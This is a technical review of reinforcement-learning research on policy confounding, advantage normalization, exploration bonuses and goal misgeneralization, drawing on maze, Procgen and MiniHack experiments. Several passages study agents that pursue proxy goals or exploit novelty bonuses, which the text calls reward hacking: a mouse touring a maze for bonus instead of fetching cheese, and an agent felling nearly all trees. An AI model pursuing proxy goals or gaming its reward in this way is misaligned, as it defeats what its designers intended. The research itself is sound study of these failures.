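Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to a score. This score can be Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, or the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the state's value under the current policy. With unlimited data, both scores produce the same average update, but with small batches they can lead to different policies.

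Suppose that a network's representation Φ treats several states as identical. Suau proves that the advantage then equals

A(s,a) = (1 − P(s,a | Φ)) · (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

P(s,a | Φ) is how often this state and action occur among all the pairs that the network represents the same way, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The first factor shrinks the score for common pairs and leaves it almost unchanged for rare ones.

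The 2025 version of Key2Door shows the agent whether it has the key. For a network that uses only location, the table gives the scores for moving right, towards the door, at the cell where the test begins. The Q-value of this move is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance that the agent takes the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
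|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the algorithm trains on Q-values, moving right without the key produces no update, because its score is 0, and the algorithm reinforces moving right with the key as strongly on the thousandth trip as on the first. If it trains on advantages instead, the update from mistakenly moving right without the key discourages moving right. In the first row, weighting each score by how often the agent makes that move gives about 0.13 for moving right with the key and 0.06 without it, so the mistake has nearly half as much influence as the success.

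In the last row, visits without the key are so rare that even a score of −0.994 has little effect on the average update. The main benefit here is probably that the score for a routine trip has shrunk to 0.006. Such trips barely change the network, so they are less likely to erase what it learned earlier.

PPO implementations usually remove this benefit by normalizing the advantages, which means subtracting their average in each batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Under the policy in the last row, the advantages in a batch of visits to this cell with the key would have a standard deviation of about 0.015. Dividing by it makes them about 67 times larger, so routine trips keep changing the network.

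Suau tested the idea in the same three worlds, again with 10 seeds, using PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Agents that trained on unnormalized advantages did well in both the training and test versions. Agents that trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions, and adding normalization back to PPO also made it fail in the test version of Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

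These results weaken the case that on-policy training is itself the problem, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from better coverage. In the T-Maze, several routes to each goal are equally short. Agents that trained on advantages kept using a variety of them, while agents that trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal. The successful agents therefore had both different update weights and wider experience late in training. Training both kinds of agent on the same recorded routes could separate the two effects, but Suau didn't run that comparison.

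He also makes no claim about more complex environments and says training on advantages doesn't guarantee a correct representation. The theorem assumes the algorithm estimates Q-values at least partly from returns the agent received. If a network predicts them instead, those predictions may leave out the same information.

Experiments on language models provide independent evidence about normalization. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, until its reward was close to the maximum. Normalization amplified the small advantages that remained, and removing it improved accuracy on separate competition problems. The gain was modest with about 40,300 training problems, probably because training had not fully converged. These results agree with Suau's account of when normalization does harm, but Qi and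 colleagues measured mathematical accuracy, not learned goals.

### Wrong goals or lost capabilities

The tests in the three grid worlds measured return, which doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or has lost a capability. The T-Maze result is consistent with either explanation.

On the first reading, the agent has learned a proxy goal. If it sees a green signal and then slides into the bottom row, a policy based only on location still takes it efficiently to a goal cell, but to the purple one instead of the green one. Its behaviour fits the objective "reach the goal at the end of your row", which earns full reward on both habitual routes. The training reward was correct throughout, so this resembles goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. Key2Door is similar, where "reach the door" is a proxy for opening it. Suau and colleagues also imagine an office robot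 that normally fetches coffee through a corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes through the printer room and returns with a copy instead of the coffee.

On the second reading, the agent has the same goal but can no longer tell which cell is correct. An agent that aims to match the signal but infers the signal from its location would behave identically on the ice. Suau and colleagues describe habits and missing information, not objectives, and they directly observed only that the network stopped using the signal. Diversion fits this reading better, because an agent that ignores its row acts as though it were still in the top one. The falling humanoids are clear failures of capability.

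*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to distinguish. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a system as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning from scratch. Otherwise, they classify the problem as one of capability. An experimenter could apply this test by briefly training settled T-Maze agents on the ice and comparing them with new ones. The settled agents still receive the signal, so they might quickly relearn to use it, but neither of the two papers on policy confounding reports such a test. Until someone runs one, the T-Maze is better evidence that late experience can replace a correct decision rule with a simpler one than that it can change an agent's goal.

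The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate model of the world can reduce capability failures but make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. Increasing coverage is a remedy that depends less on the distinction. On either reading, late experience of switching rows in the T-Maze would reward using the signal.

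Shah and colleagues describe a case that is easier to interpret as a wrong goal. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent learns continuously, without environment resets, and earns reward by chopping trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. At first it chops so badly that there are usually plenty of trees, and in its experience chopping faster is always better. That experience fits both the intended goal of sustainable chopping and the proxy of chopping as fast as possible. Once the agent is skilled enough for the difference to matter, it cuts down almost all the trees and earns almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learns from this scarcity to leave trees standing when few remain. In runs where the regrowth rate could fall to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

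## Experiments with exploration bonuses and exploration phases

Random actions kept agents' experience varied in some of Suau and colleagues' mazes but not in Key2Door, where a useful detour requires several consecutive actions that the agent would not usually take. Exploration bonuses and separate exploration phases can produce such detours, and researchers have tested both in environments whose levels change from one episode to the next. These experiments measured return on new levels, not which goal the agent had learned, so they provide only indirect evidence about goals.

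### Counting visits over all training or within one episode

When levels change, a count-based bonus needs a rule for when the counts start again from zero. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared two versions:

global bonus = 1 / √N(ψ(s))

episodic bonus = 1 if N_e(ψ(s)) = 1, otherwise 0

N counts visits over all of training, and N_e counts visits within the current episode. The function ψ selects the feature to count, such as the agent's position or the text message on the screen.

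They tested both bonuses in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. In MultiRoom, the agent has to cross several rooms to reach an exit, which gives the only reward. The episode ends if the agent touches a wall of lava. Agents without a bonus earned almost no reward in any of these tasks. The table gives the average reward over five runs, including results for the two bonuses multiplied together.

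| Task | Maps in training | Feature counted | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Position | 0.99 | 0.83 | not reported |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Position | 0.59 | 0.92 | not reported |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Position | 0.23 | 0.98 | not reported |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Position | 0.02 | 0.78 | not reported |
| MultiRoom | New map every episode | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
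| Corridors | 1 | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | New map every episode | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | New map every episode | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The global bonus fails when there are many maps because visits in one map reduce the bonus for the same position in all the others. After 10,000 visits to a position, the global bonus there is 0.01, even if the current map has its exit there, while the episodic bonus is still 1.

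In Corridors, by contrast, an agent that has time to follow only one corridor per episode gets the same episodic bonus whichever it chooses, so it has no reason to try a different one in the next episode. A global bonus shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried, which pushes it towards the others.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the feature being counted. A message such as "The door opens!" signals progress in every map, so a global count of messages works where a global count of positions earned no reward. Henaff and colleagues conclude that global bonuses suit features whose value stays about the same from level to level.

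Rare distinguishing mazes could cause the same difficulty. Suppose one maze in a thousand has its cheese on the far side. The mouse may have searched the far side of hundreds of ordinary mazes before it meets one, so a bonus based on global position counts would give it almost no reward for going there. An episodic bonus would still reward the visit. A global bonus would also work if it counted the cheese and mouse positions together, because the rare maze would then be novel. But choosing to count the cheese's position requires some idea of what separates the goals.

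Multiplying the global and episodic bonuses works better than adding them, probably because the global bonus shrinks during training while the episodic one resets every episode and comes to dominate the sum. But in Habitat, a simulator with 1,000 realistic houses, the product did better than global bonuses and worse than an episodic one.

### When no state occurs twice

Bonuses based on counting observations within an episode fail if every observation is unique. Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up clocks, television screens and trees moving outside the window. In MiniHack, the time counter included in observations made a standard episodic count useless. Counting positions instead solved MultiRoom but not a task called Freeze, and counting messages solved Freeze but not MultiRoom.

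Their elliptical bonus replaces the count with a measure of how different a state is from earlier ones in the episode:

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that a network calculates from the state, the sum runs over the episode's earlier states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. Suppose φ has two components, nine earlier states all had φ = (1, 0), and λ = 0.1. Another state with φ = (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/9.1, or about 0.11, while a state with φ = (0, 1) gets 1/0.1 = 10. If each state has its own component, the bonus is roughly one divided by the number of visits to that state in the episode.

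The network learns the feature encoding φ by predicting which action led from one state to the next. This encourages it to drop details that the agent's actions don't affect, such as trees outside a window. The method outperformed earlier bonuses across 16 MiniHack tasks and didn't need hand-picked features.

For the mouse, the same filter might remove information about where the cheese is, because predicting whether the mouse moved left or right requires its position and the walls, but not the location of untouched cheese. The bonus would still send the mouse to new parts of each maze, but it wouldn't treat a maze with the cheese in an unusual place as new.

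### Early results on unseen game levels

More exploration during training can also raise return on levels the agent has never seen. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first showed this in a 5-by-5 grid, where the agent always started in one corner during training and in another during testing. The agent stored a separate value for every state, so generalization by a neural network played no part. ε-greedy agents did badly from the new corner even at their best setting, which took a random action 90 percent of the time. Agents that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route.

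They then built a method called EDE for larger environments. It trains several predictors of the return and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · σ(s,a)

where Q is the average prediction and σ measures how much the predictors disagree because of limited data. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of c, so some of them keep exploring strongly until training ends.

On the 16 Procgen games, EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it extends. The results varied widely between games:

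| Game | PPO, test score | EDE, test score |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 0.7 |

EDE did worse than PPO on CoinRun and Maze, two games that Langosco and colleagues adapted to study which goals agents learn. It scored only 6.6 on CoinRun's training levels, so it had trouble even learning the game. But on Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the algorithm it modified. Crafter creates a new world for every episode and has no separate test levels, so this result shows more efficient learning across varied worlds, not transfer to unseen ones.

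Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration may have helped partly by improving training performance. In many Procgen games, methods that score well on training levels also tend to score well on new ones.

Their discussion of BigFish is more relevant to the question of goals. The agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one. In a simplified version, moving up at the start of the training level leads quickly to food and also avoids the big fish. An agent that only repeats this route has experience consistent with both "move up" and "avoid the big fish". If it explores and meets the big fish from several directions, it can learn that moving up doesn't always avoid it. In the test level the big fish is above the agent, so moving up is dangerous. The argument that exploration could favour the intended behaviour is plausible, but the example is hypothetical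 and the Procgen scores don't test it.

### A background colour that predicts the right move

Weltevrede and colleagues built a small, cross-shaped world in which a similar ambiguity can be checked exactly. The goal is a green square in the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour and starts the agent at the tip of a different arm. The agent can move along an arm or directly from one tip to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre and 0 otherwise.

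The best route in each context is straight along the starting arm, so each of the four background colours always goes with a single direction. For example, one colour always goes with moving down, because the agent starts from the top. An agent that only follows the best routes can choose every move by colour and ignore where it is.

The best routes cover only a quarter of the states the agent could reach, not counting the goal. If the agent also visits the other three arms in each context, each colour appears equally often with each of the four correct moves. Colour then no longer predicts the correct move, so the agent has to use its position.

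The test used a white background, which no training context can produce. Over 100 runs, PPO agents learned all four training contexts but often failed on white. Agents that began their training episodes with random moves learned more slowly, reached similar training performance and did much better on white. Exploring the training contexts improved performance in contexts that no exploration could reach, because it removed from the training data a coincidence that held only on the best routes. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the same examples so that it learns to ignore irrelevant details.

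Policy confounding is closely related, since here too the misleading correlation depends on the agent's own routes. But the colour rule is a shortcut for choosing moves, and an agent that relies on it may get lost on white, so the experiment doesn't show a competent agent pursuing a different goal. It also can't distinguish "reach the green square" from "reach the centre", because the green square is in the centre in every training and test context. The two goals always earn the same reward, so even an agent with a perfect test score could be pursuing either.

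### Explore first, then train

The random moves in the cross world came from a method called Explore-Go, which changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K.
2. For k steps, explore without regard to reward, either at random or by following a novelty bonus.
3. Treat the state reached as the start of the episode, and let the agent act as it normally would in training.
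4. Train the agent only on what happens after step k.

The method also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because its training data differ from ordinary data only in where episodes start. Discarding the exploratory steps makes training somewhat less efficient, but a separate exploration policy can learn from them.

They are discarded to avoid the inaccurate value estimates that exploratory data can produce. With a discount factor of 0.99, overestimating the next state's value by 0.4 makes the training target for the current state 0.396 too high. After Explore-Go reaches an unusual state, the agent follows its own policy, so it collects data on what actually happens from there.

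Weltevrede and colleagues studied this trade-off in Four Rooms, with 200 training levels, 200 unreachable test levels and 20 runs per method. They first widened coverage by adding a small fraction of random moves to DQN's replay buffer. Return on the training levels barely changed, and return on the test levels rose slightly even though the value estimates became less accurate.

Explore-Go did considerably better than this. The part of EDE that gives each parallel copy of the agent a different amount of exploration covered a larger share of all possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go but got a lower return on the test levels. Its value estimates were much less accurate and improved slowly. Raising DQN's bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.5 also increased coverage, but it didn't make the value estimates more accurate and led to worse test results than Explore-Go's.

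The most direct evidence comes from a version of Explore-Go that kept the exploratory steps in the buffer. This version had more varied data, but its value error was higher and its test return was lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the exploratory steps also left less room for other experience. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results suggest a trade-off between coverage and accuracy but don't prove it.

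Explore-Go also had an advantage in some larger environments. In a first-person maze game with 4 goal locations in training and 14 in testing, it matched the standard agent in training and did better in testing. In two simulated robot tasks, the gain was slight and of doubtful significance when the agent received exact measurements of the robot's state, but with camera images the gain was clear in at least one task. Most of these tasks involve reaching a place or position, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task.

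### What a count of visits leaves out

The EDE component tried a larger share of state-action pairs than Explore-Go, so a measure based only on visits would have ranked these methods wrongly, even for predicting return. Measuring only the data still in the buffer would help detect late narrowing, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the buffer can contain varied states with inaccurate training targets. Combining coverage with value error would predict return better. In Four Rooms, the error can be calculated exactly because the environment is small enough to work out the optimal value of every state. In larger environments, a designer would have to estimate it, perhaps by comparing predicted with actual returns from unusual states.

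The theoretical results in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* support the same conclusion. In one three-state example, every policy that maximizes the entropy of its state visits skips the only action that would reveal how the environment works. This result applies to policies that maximize this entropy exactly, so a learning agent might still try that action by chance during training.

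Even accurate values don't identify the goal if the agent's experience never distinguishes between the candidate goals. Explore-Go could help in the mazes with levers. If the agent pulls the lever during the exploration phase in one episode out of ten, one training episode in ten starts with the cheese already moved. State coverage would in effect raise the share of levels that distinguish the goals to 10 percent, about the share at which ordinary training became robust in Cheese in the Corner. Nobody appears to have tried this, or to have published any experiment that varies an exploration bonus or exploration phase and measures whether agents pursue a proxy.

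### The bonus as part of the objective

A bonus affects more than where an agent goes. In the usual set-up, the agent trains on

r_total(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · b(s,a)

where r is the designer's reward, b is the bonus and β sets its weight. Unless the bonus disappears, the best policy for this sum can differ from the best policy for r.

Even a small bonus can keep the mouse from fetching the cheese. Delaying a reward with a present value of V by one step reduces the agent's return by (1 − γ) · V. With γ = 0.95 and cheese ten steps away, V is about 0.60, so each step of delay reduces the return by about 0.03. If the randomly changing display described earlier gives a lasting bonus of more than 0.03 per step, the mouse gets a higher return by never fetching the cheese. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe this as the "noisy TV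 problem". They also mention "dancing with skulls", a version in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an agent with a novelty bonus seeks out risky situations.

A global count-based bonus avoids this in the long run if the number of states is finite, because each state's bonus shrinks towards zero. But as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, some bonuses don't fade in noisy environments, because they don't separate what the agent could still learn from randomness it can never predict. EDE's bonus therefore responds only to disagreement due to limited data. In Procgen, a simpler method whose bonus mixed the two kinds of uncertainty did worse than using no such bonus.

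Episodic bonuses never fade, because they start again in every episode, but they are often the better choice when levels vary. With a discount factor of 0.999, as in the cheese experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each step of delay lowers the value of a reward of 1 by only about 0.001. If the bonus for each new square is larger than that, the best policy has the mouse tour the maze before eating the cheese, provided there is enough time. This would be closer to reward hacking, because the mouse would be exploiting a flaw in the bonus the designer added. It wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization, since the mouse would be doing exactly what its training reward encourages.

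It is less clear whether novelty-seeking persists once the bonus is gone. It might, because old bonuses can remain in the agent's value estimates, a problem noted in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020). Suppose a mouse receives a bonus for entering a side passage and never goes back. Its value estimate for that passage still includes the bonus, because no later experience has corrected it. If training then stops, that estimate can still influence the mouse's choices in deployment.

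No experiment appears to test for this directly. High return without a bonus is weak evidence against it. In Four Rooms, for example, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal at any time within 100 steps, and the published scores aren't discounted. An agent that looked around before going to the goal would score as well as one that went straight there.

One precaution is to keep the bonus out of the values that the agent uses after training. The DQN agents in Four Rooms learned one set of values for reward and another for novelty, and combined them only when choosing actions during training. EDE also uses its bonus to choose actions and doesn't add it to the reward. An agent trained this way can still learn from the places it visited for their novelty, but its reward estimates don't include the bonus for going there.

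### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

When the bonus must be part of the reward, the simplest safeguard is to phase it out. Policy-invariant explicit shaping multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0 before training ends, so the last part of training uses only the designer's reward. This removes the incentive to seek novelty, but it also ends the extra exploration when agents tend to settle on one route, so policy confounding could return.

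Another approach is potential-based shaping, which goes back to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential at the end is zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. They can guide learning, but they can't make a worse policy earn more total reward than a better one.

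Novelty bonuses don't usually have this form, because they depend on the agent's history. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert them by giving the bonuses as usual and subtracting their total, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 given 40 steps before the end leads to a final deduction of about 0.15. In two small grid worlds, this prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the idea to a wider family of deductions, including some made after a fixed delay. The proofs assume that episodes end and that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

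These guarantees concern the best policy, not how easily an agent finds it. Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested phasing out the bonus and both kinds of deduction in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none did better than an ordinary novelty bonus. Long episodes are probably part of the reason the deductions did no better. At γ = 0.99, the deduction for a bonus of 0.1 received 1,000 steps before the end is about 2,300.

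Their alternative, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are best. It compares the agent's estimates of future reward with and without the bonus, then adjusts the bonus just enough to keep the originally best actions ranked above the others. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained with the ordinary bonus. The ideal version uses exact values for the best policy, but a real agent has only its critic's estimates. The protection is therefore weaker where those estimates are wrong, which is most likely in unusual states.

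Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the potential over what the agent knows instead of only where it is. They prove that bonuses of this form resist reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. One example is the share of a maze's squares that the mouse has visited, which never falls and can't exceed 1, so the mouse can't collect bonuses from it forever.

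All these methods keep the bonus from distorting the designer's reward, but they don't settle which goal the agent learns when several goals fit that reward equally well. If going to the cheese and going to the corner are both optimal in every training maze, both remain optimal after any adjustment that preserves the set of optimal policies.

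## Experiments on goals that training never separates

Experimenters have tested which goal an agent adopts when training rewards two goals equally. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then made them choose between an object with only that colour and one with only that shape.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues placed their yellow line at random in each training maze, so position couldn't serve as a proxy the way it had in CoinRun and the corner maze. In the test mazes, the agent took the yellow gem over the red line 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

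In many tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time.

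Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that were always visible. They also removed dead ends so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility can't be the whole explanation.

### The same training with different random seeds

They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent in the same 1,000 mazes. Most remained competent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent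 of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 percent of mazes as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agents with the same network, algorithm and task had learned to pursue different things.

The likely reason is that an agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can find a yellow line through either grid and earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes to the gem. In the green grid, the green line looks just like the line the agent trained on, but the gem is equally bright, so an agent that relies on this grid and chooses the line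 must also be responding to its shape or size.

To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Roughly equal numbers preferred a red line and a green line, although many agents had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both grids. The preference between red and green explained 56 percent of the variation in how often the agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape is therefore partly a preference for one colour grid, which seems to depend on chance.

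This account does not explain every result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid against black, so they had no choice of grid. They still split about evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

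Of 512 agents that trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter who trained ten such agents would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing this result.

### Scores for 24 objects

Brown and Young studied such ties across many more combinations of features. Each of their 8-by-8 training mazes contained a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Twelve agents trained on one object each. In a second stage, copies of each agent trained on eight red or black objects, one object per copy, which produced another 96 agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Other agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total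 to 298.

When the only object in a training maze is a red cross, "reach red things", "reach crosses" and "reach any object" all earn the same reward. The test mazes separated these goals by containing two different objects each. Using every possible pair from a set of 24 objects gave 276 test environments. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never appeared on a training goal.

Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players:

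P(A is reached before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. These scores predicted 89.73 percent of held-out choices, excluding near-ties, so an agent that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C.

Most objects scored lower than reaching nothing, so the typical agent hadn't learned to go to every object it saw. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

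Brown and Young scored each feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning that agents trained on it valued it most. The least salient was black, which was also the colour of the walls. Colour sometimes mattered more than shape. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and valued diamonds only weakly, whereas one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

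### Effects of training order

Agents often continued to value the features of their first goal after a second stage of training that never rewarded those features. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also came to value crosses. Results were similar across the two-stage agents, whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

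An existing value could also block a new one. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent already went to red objects, so it could earn reward in the second stage without learning about crosses. The training curves support this explanation. Average reward often fell when the goal changed, but in some runs it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

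Order matters when two goals share a feature. In such pairs, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It simulates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the 4.8 million in the real network:

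1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for its colour and its shape and a 0 for each of the other eight features.
2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten adjustable numbers. The salience matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of others.
3. Convert the goal's value into a probability of reaching it instead of reaching nothing: p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
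4. Change w in 100 small steps to increase p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p from approaching 1.
5. For a second stage, repeat the process with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

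The last step fits 57 numbers in total, and all the simulated agents share them. Without a distractor, the updates stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. If the goal already has a value of v₀ when a stage begins, training only has to make up the difference. An object φ′ then gains

(1/τ − v₀) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where φ is the training goal. The product SSᵀ measures how similar two features are in their effect on learning, and its diagonal entries measure how salient each feature is. The entry is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

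The table applies this formula to four training histories, using the fitted numbers but starting all values at zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

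The simulation reproduces all the main findings. Red has a higher value than diamond but a lower value than cross. The diamond's value hardly falls during the second stage, which never rewards it. After training on a red diamond, red crosses already have a value of 0.60, so only 0.83 remains to be gained, and the cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which partly inspired the method, predicts the same kind of blocking.

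Brown and Young tested the method on training histories that were not used to fit it, including two kinds that were not in the fitting data at all. The table shows the average error, measured as the KL divergence between actual and predicted choices (lower is better).

| Fitted on | Tested on | Full method | Ignoring order | Last stage only | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of histories | Remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
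| One-stage training | Two-stage training | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No distractors | Distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The method's error on two-stage agents was about half that of random guessing, even using data only from one-stage training. Ignoring the first stage made its predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse. Order effects are therefore real but explain little of the overall variation, though Brown and Young suspect their method doesn't capture them fully.

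When fitted to all the data, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.03 percent without episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices, so it could be improved. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and the experiments with yellow lines suggest that another seed could have reversed some preferences. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for average patterns, but it doesn't show how much any one agent's preferences would vary.

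### What a distractor changes

A distractor, a second object in the training maze that has no effect on reward, can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing situation. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus. An agent that pursues any red object will sometimes go to the plus first, losing 0.1 reward per step, and can lose up to 20 over the episode if it stays there. An agent that pursues crosses avoids this loss. A blue plus would be less useful, because an agent could still identify the goal by either its color or its shape.

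The simulation includes this effect. With a distractor, the agent can reach the goal, reach the distractor or reach nothing, with probabilities p_g, p_d and p_0. Each update to w is then proportional to

(1 − p_g) · Sᵀφ_g − p_d · Sᵀφ_d

so it raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's. For a red cross and a red plus, red appears in both terms, and its net coefficient is 1 − p_g − p_d, which equals p_0. If the three outcomes are equally likely at first, and features are equally salient and don't affect each other, the push on cross is twice the push on red. As the agent learns to reach some object in every episode, p_0 approaches zero and so does the push on red, while cross keeps gaining value as long as the agent sometimes goes to the plus.

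The evidence that real agents respond this way is indirect. When fitted only to agents without distractors, the method predicted the choices of agents with distractors about as well as it predicted held-out histories in general. But Brown and Young didn't test a version that ignored distractors, so it's unknown how much this term contributes. They chart the values of individual agents trained with distractors but don't report an average difference between otherwise identical agents with and without a distractor.

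### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The opposite results may be partly due to the size of the objects in the image. In the largest mazes of Langosco and colleagues, any visible object took up one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much of a shape. Brown and Young drew each maze square 16 pixels wide. Object size can't explain everything, because squares in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were about 13 pixels wide, and most agents there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

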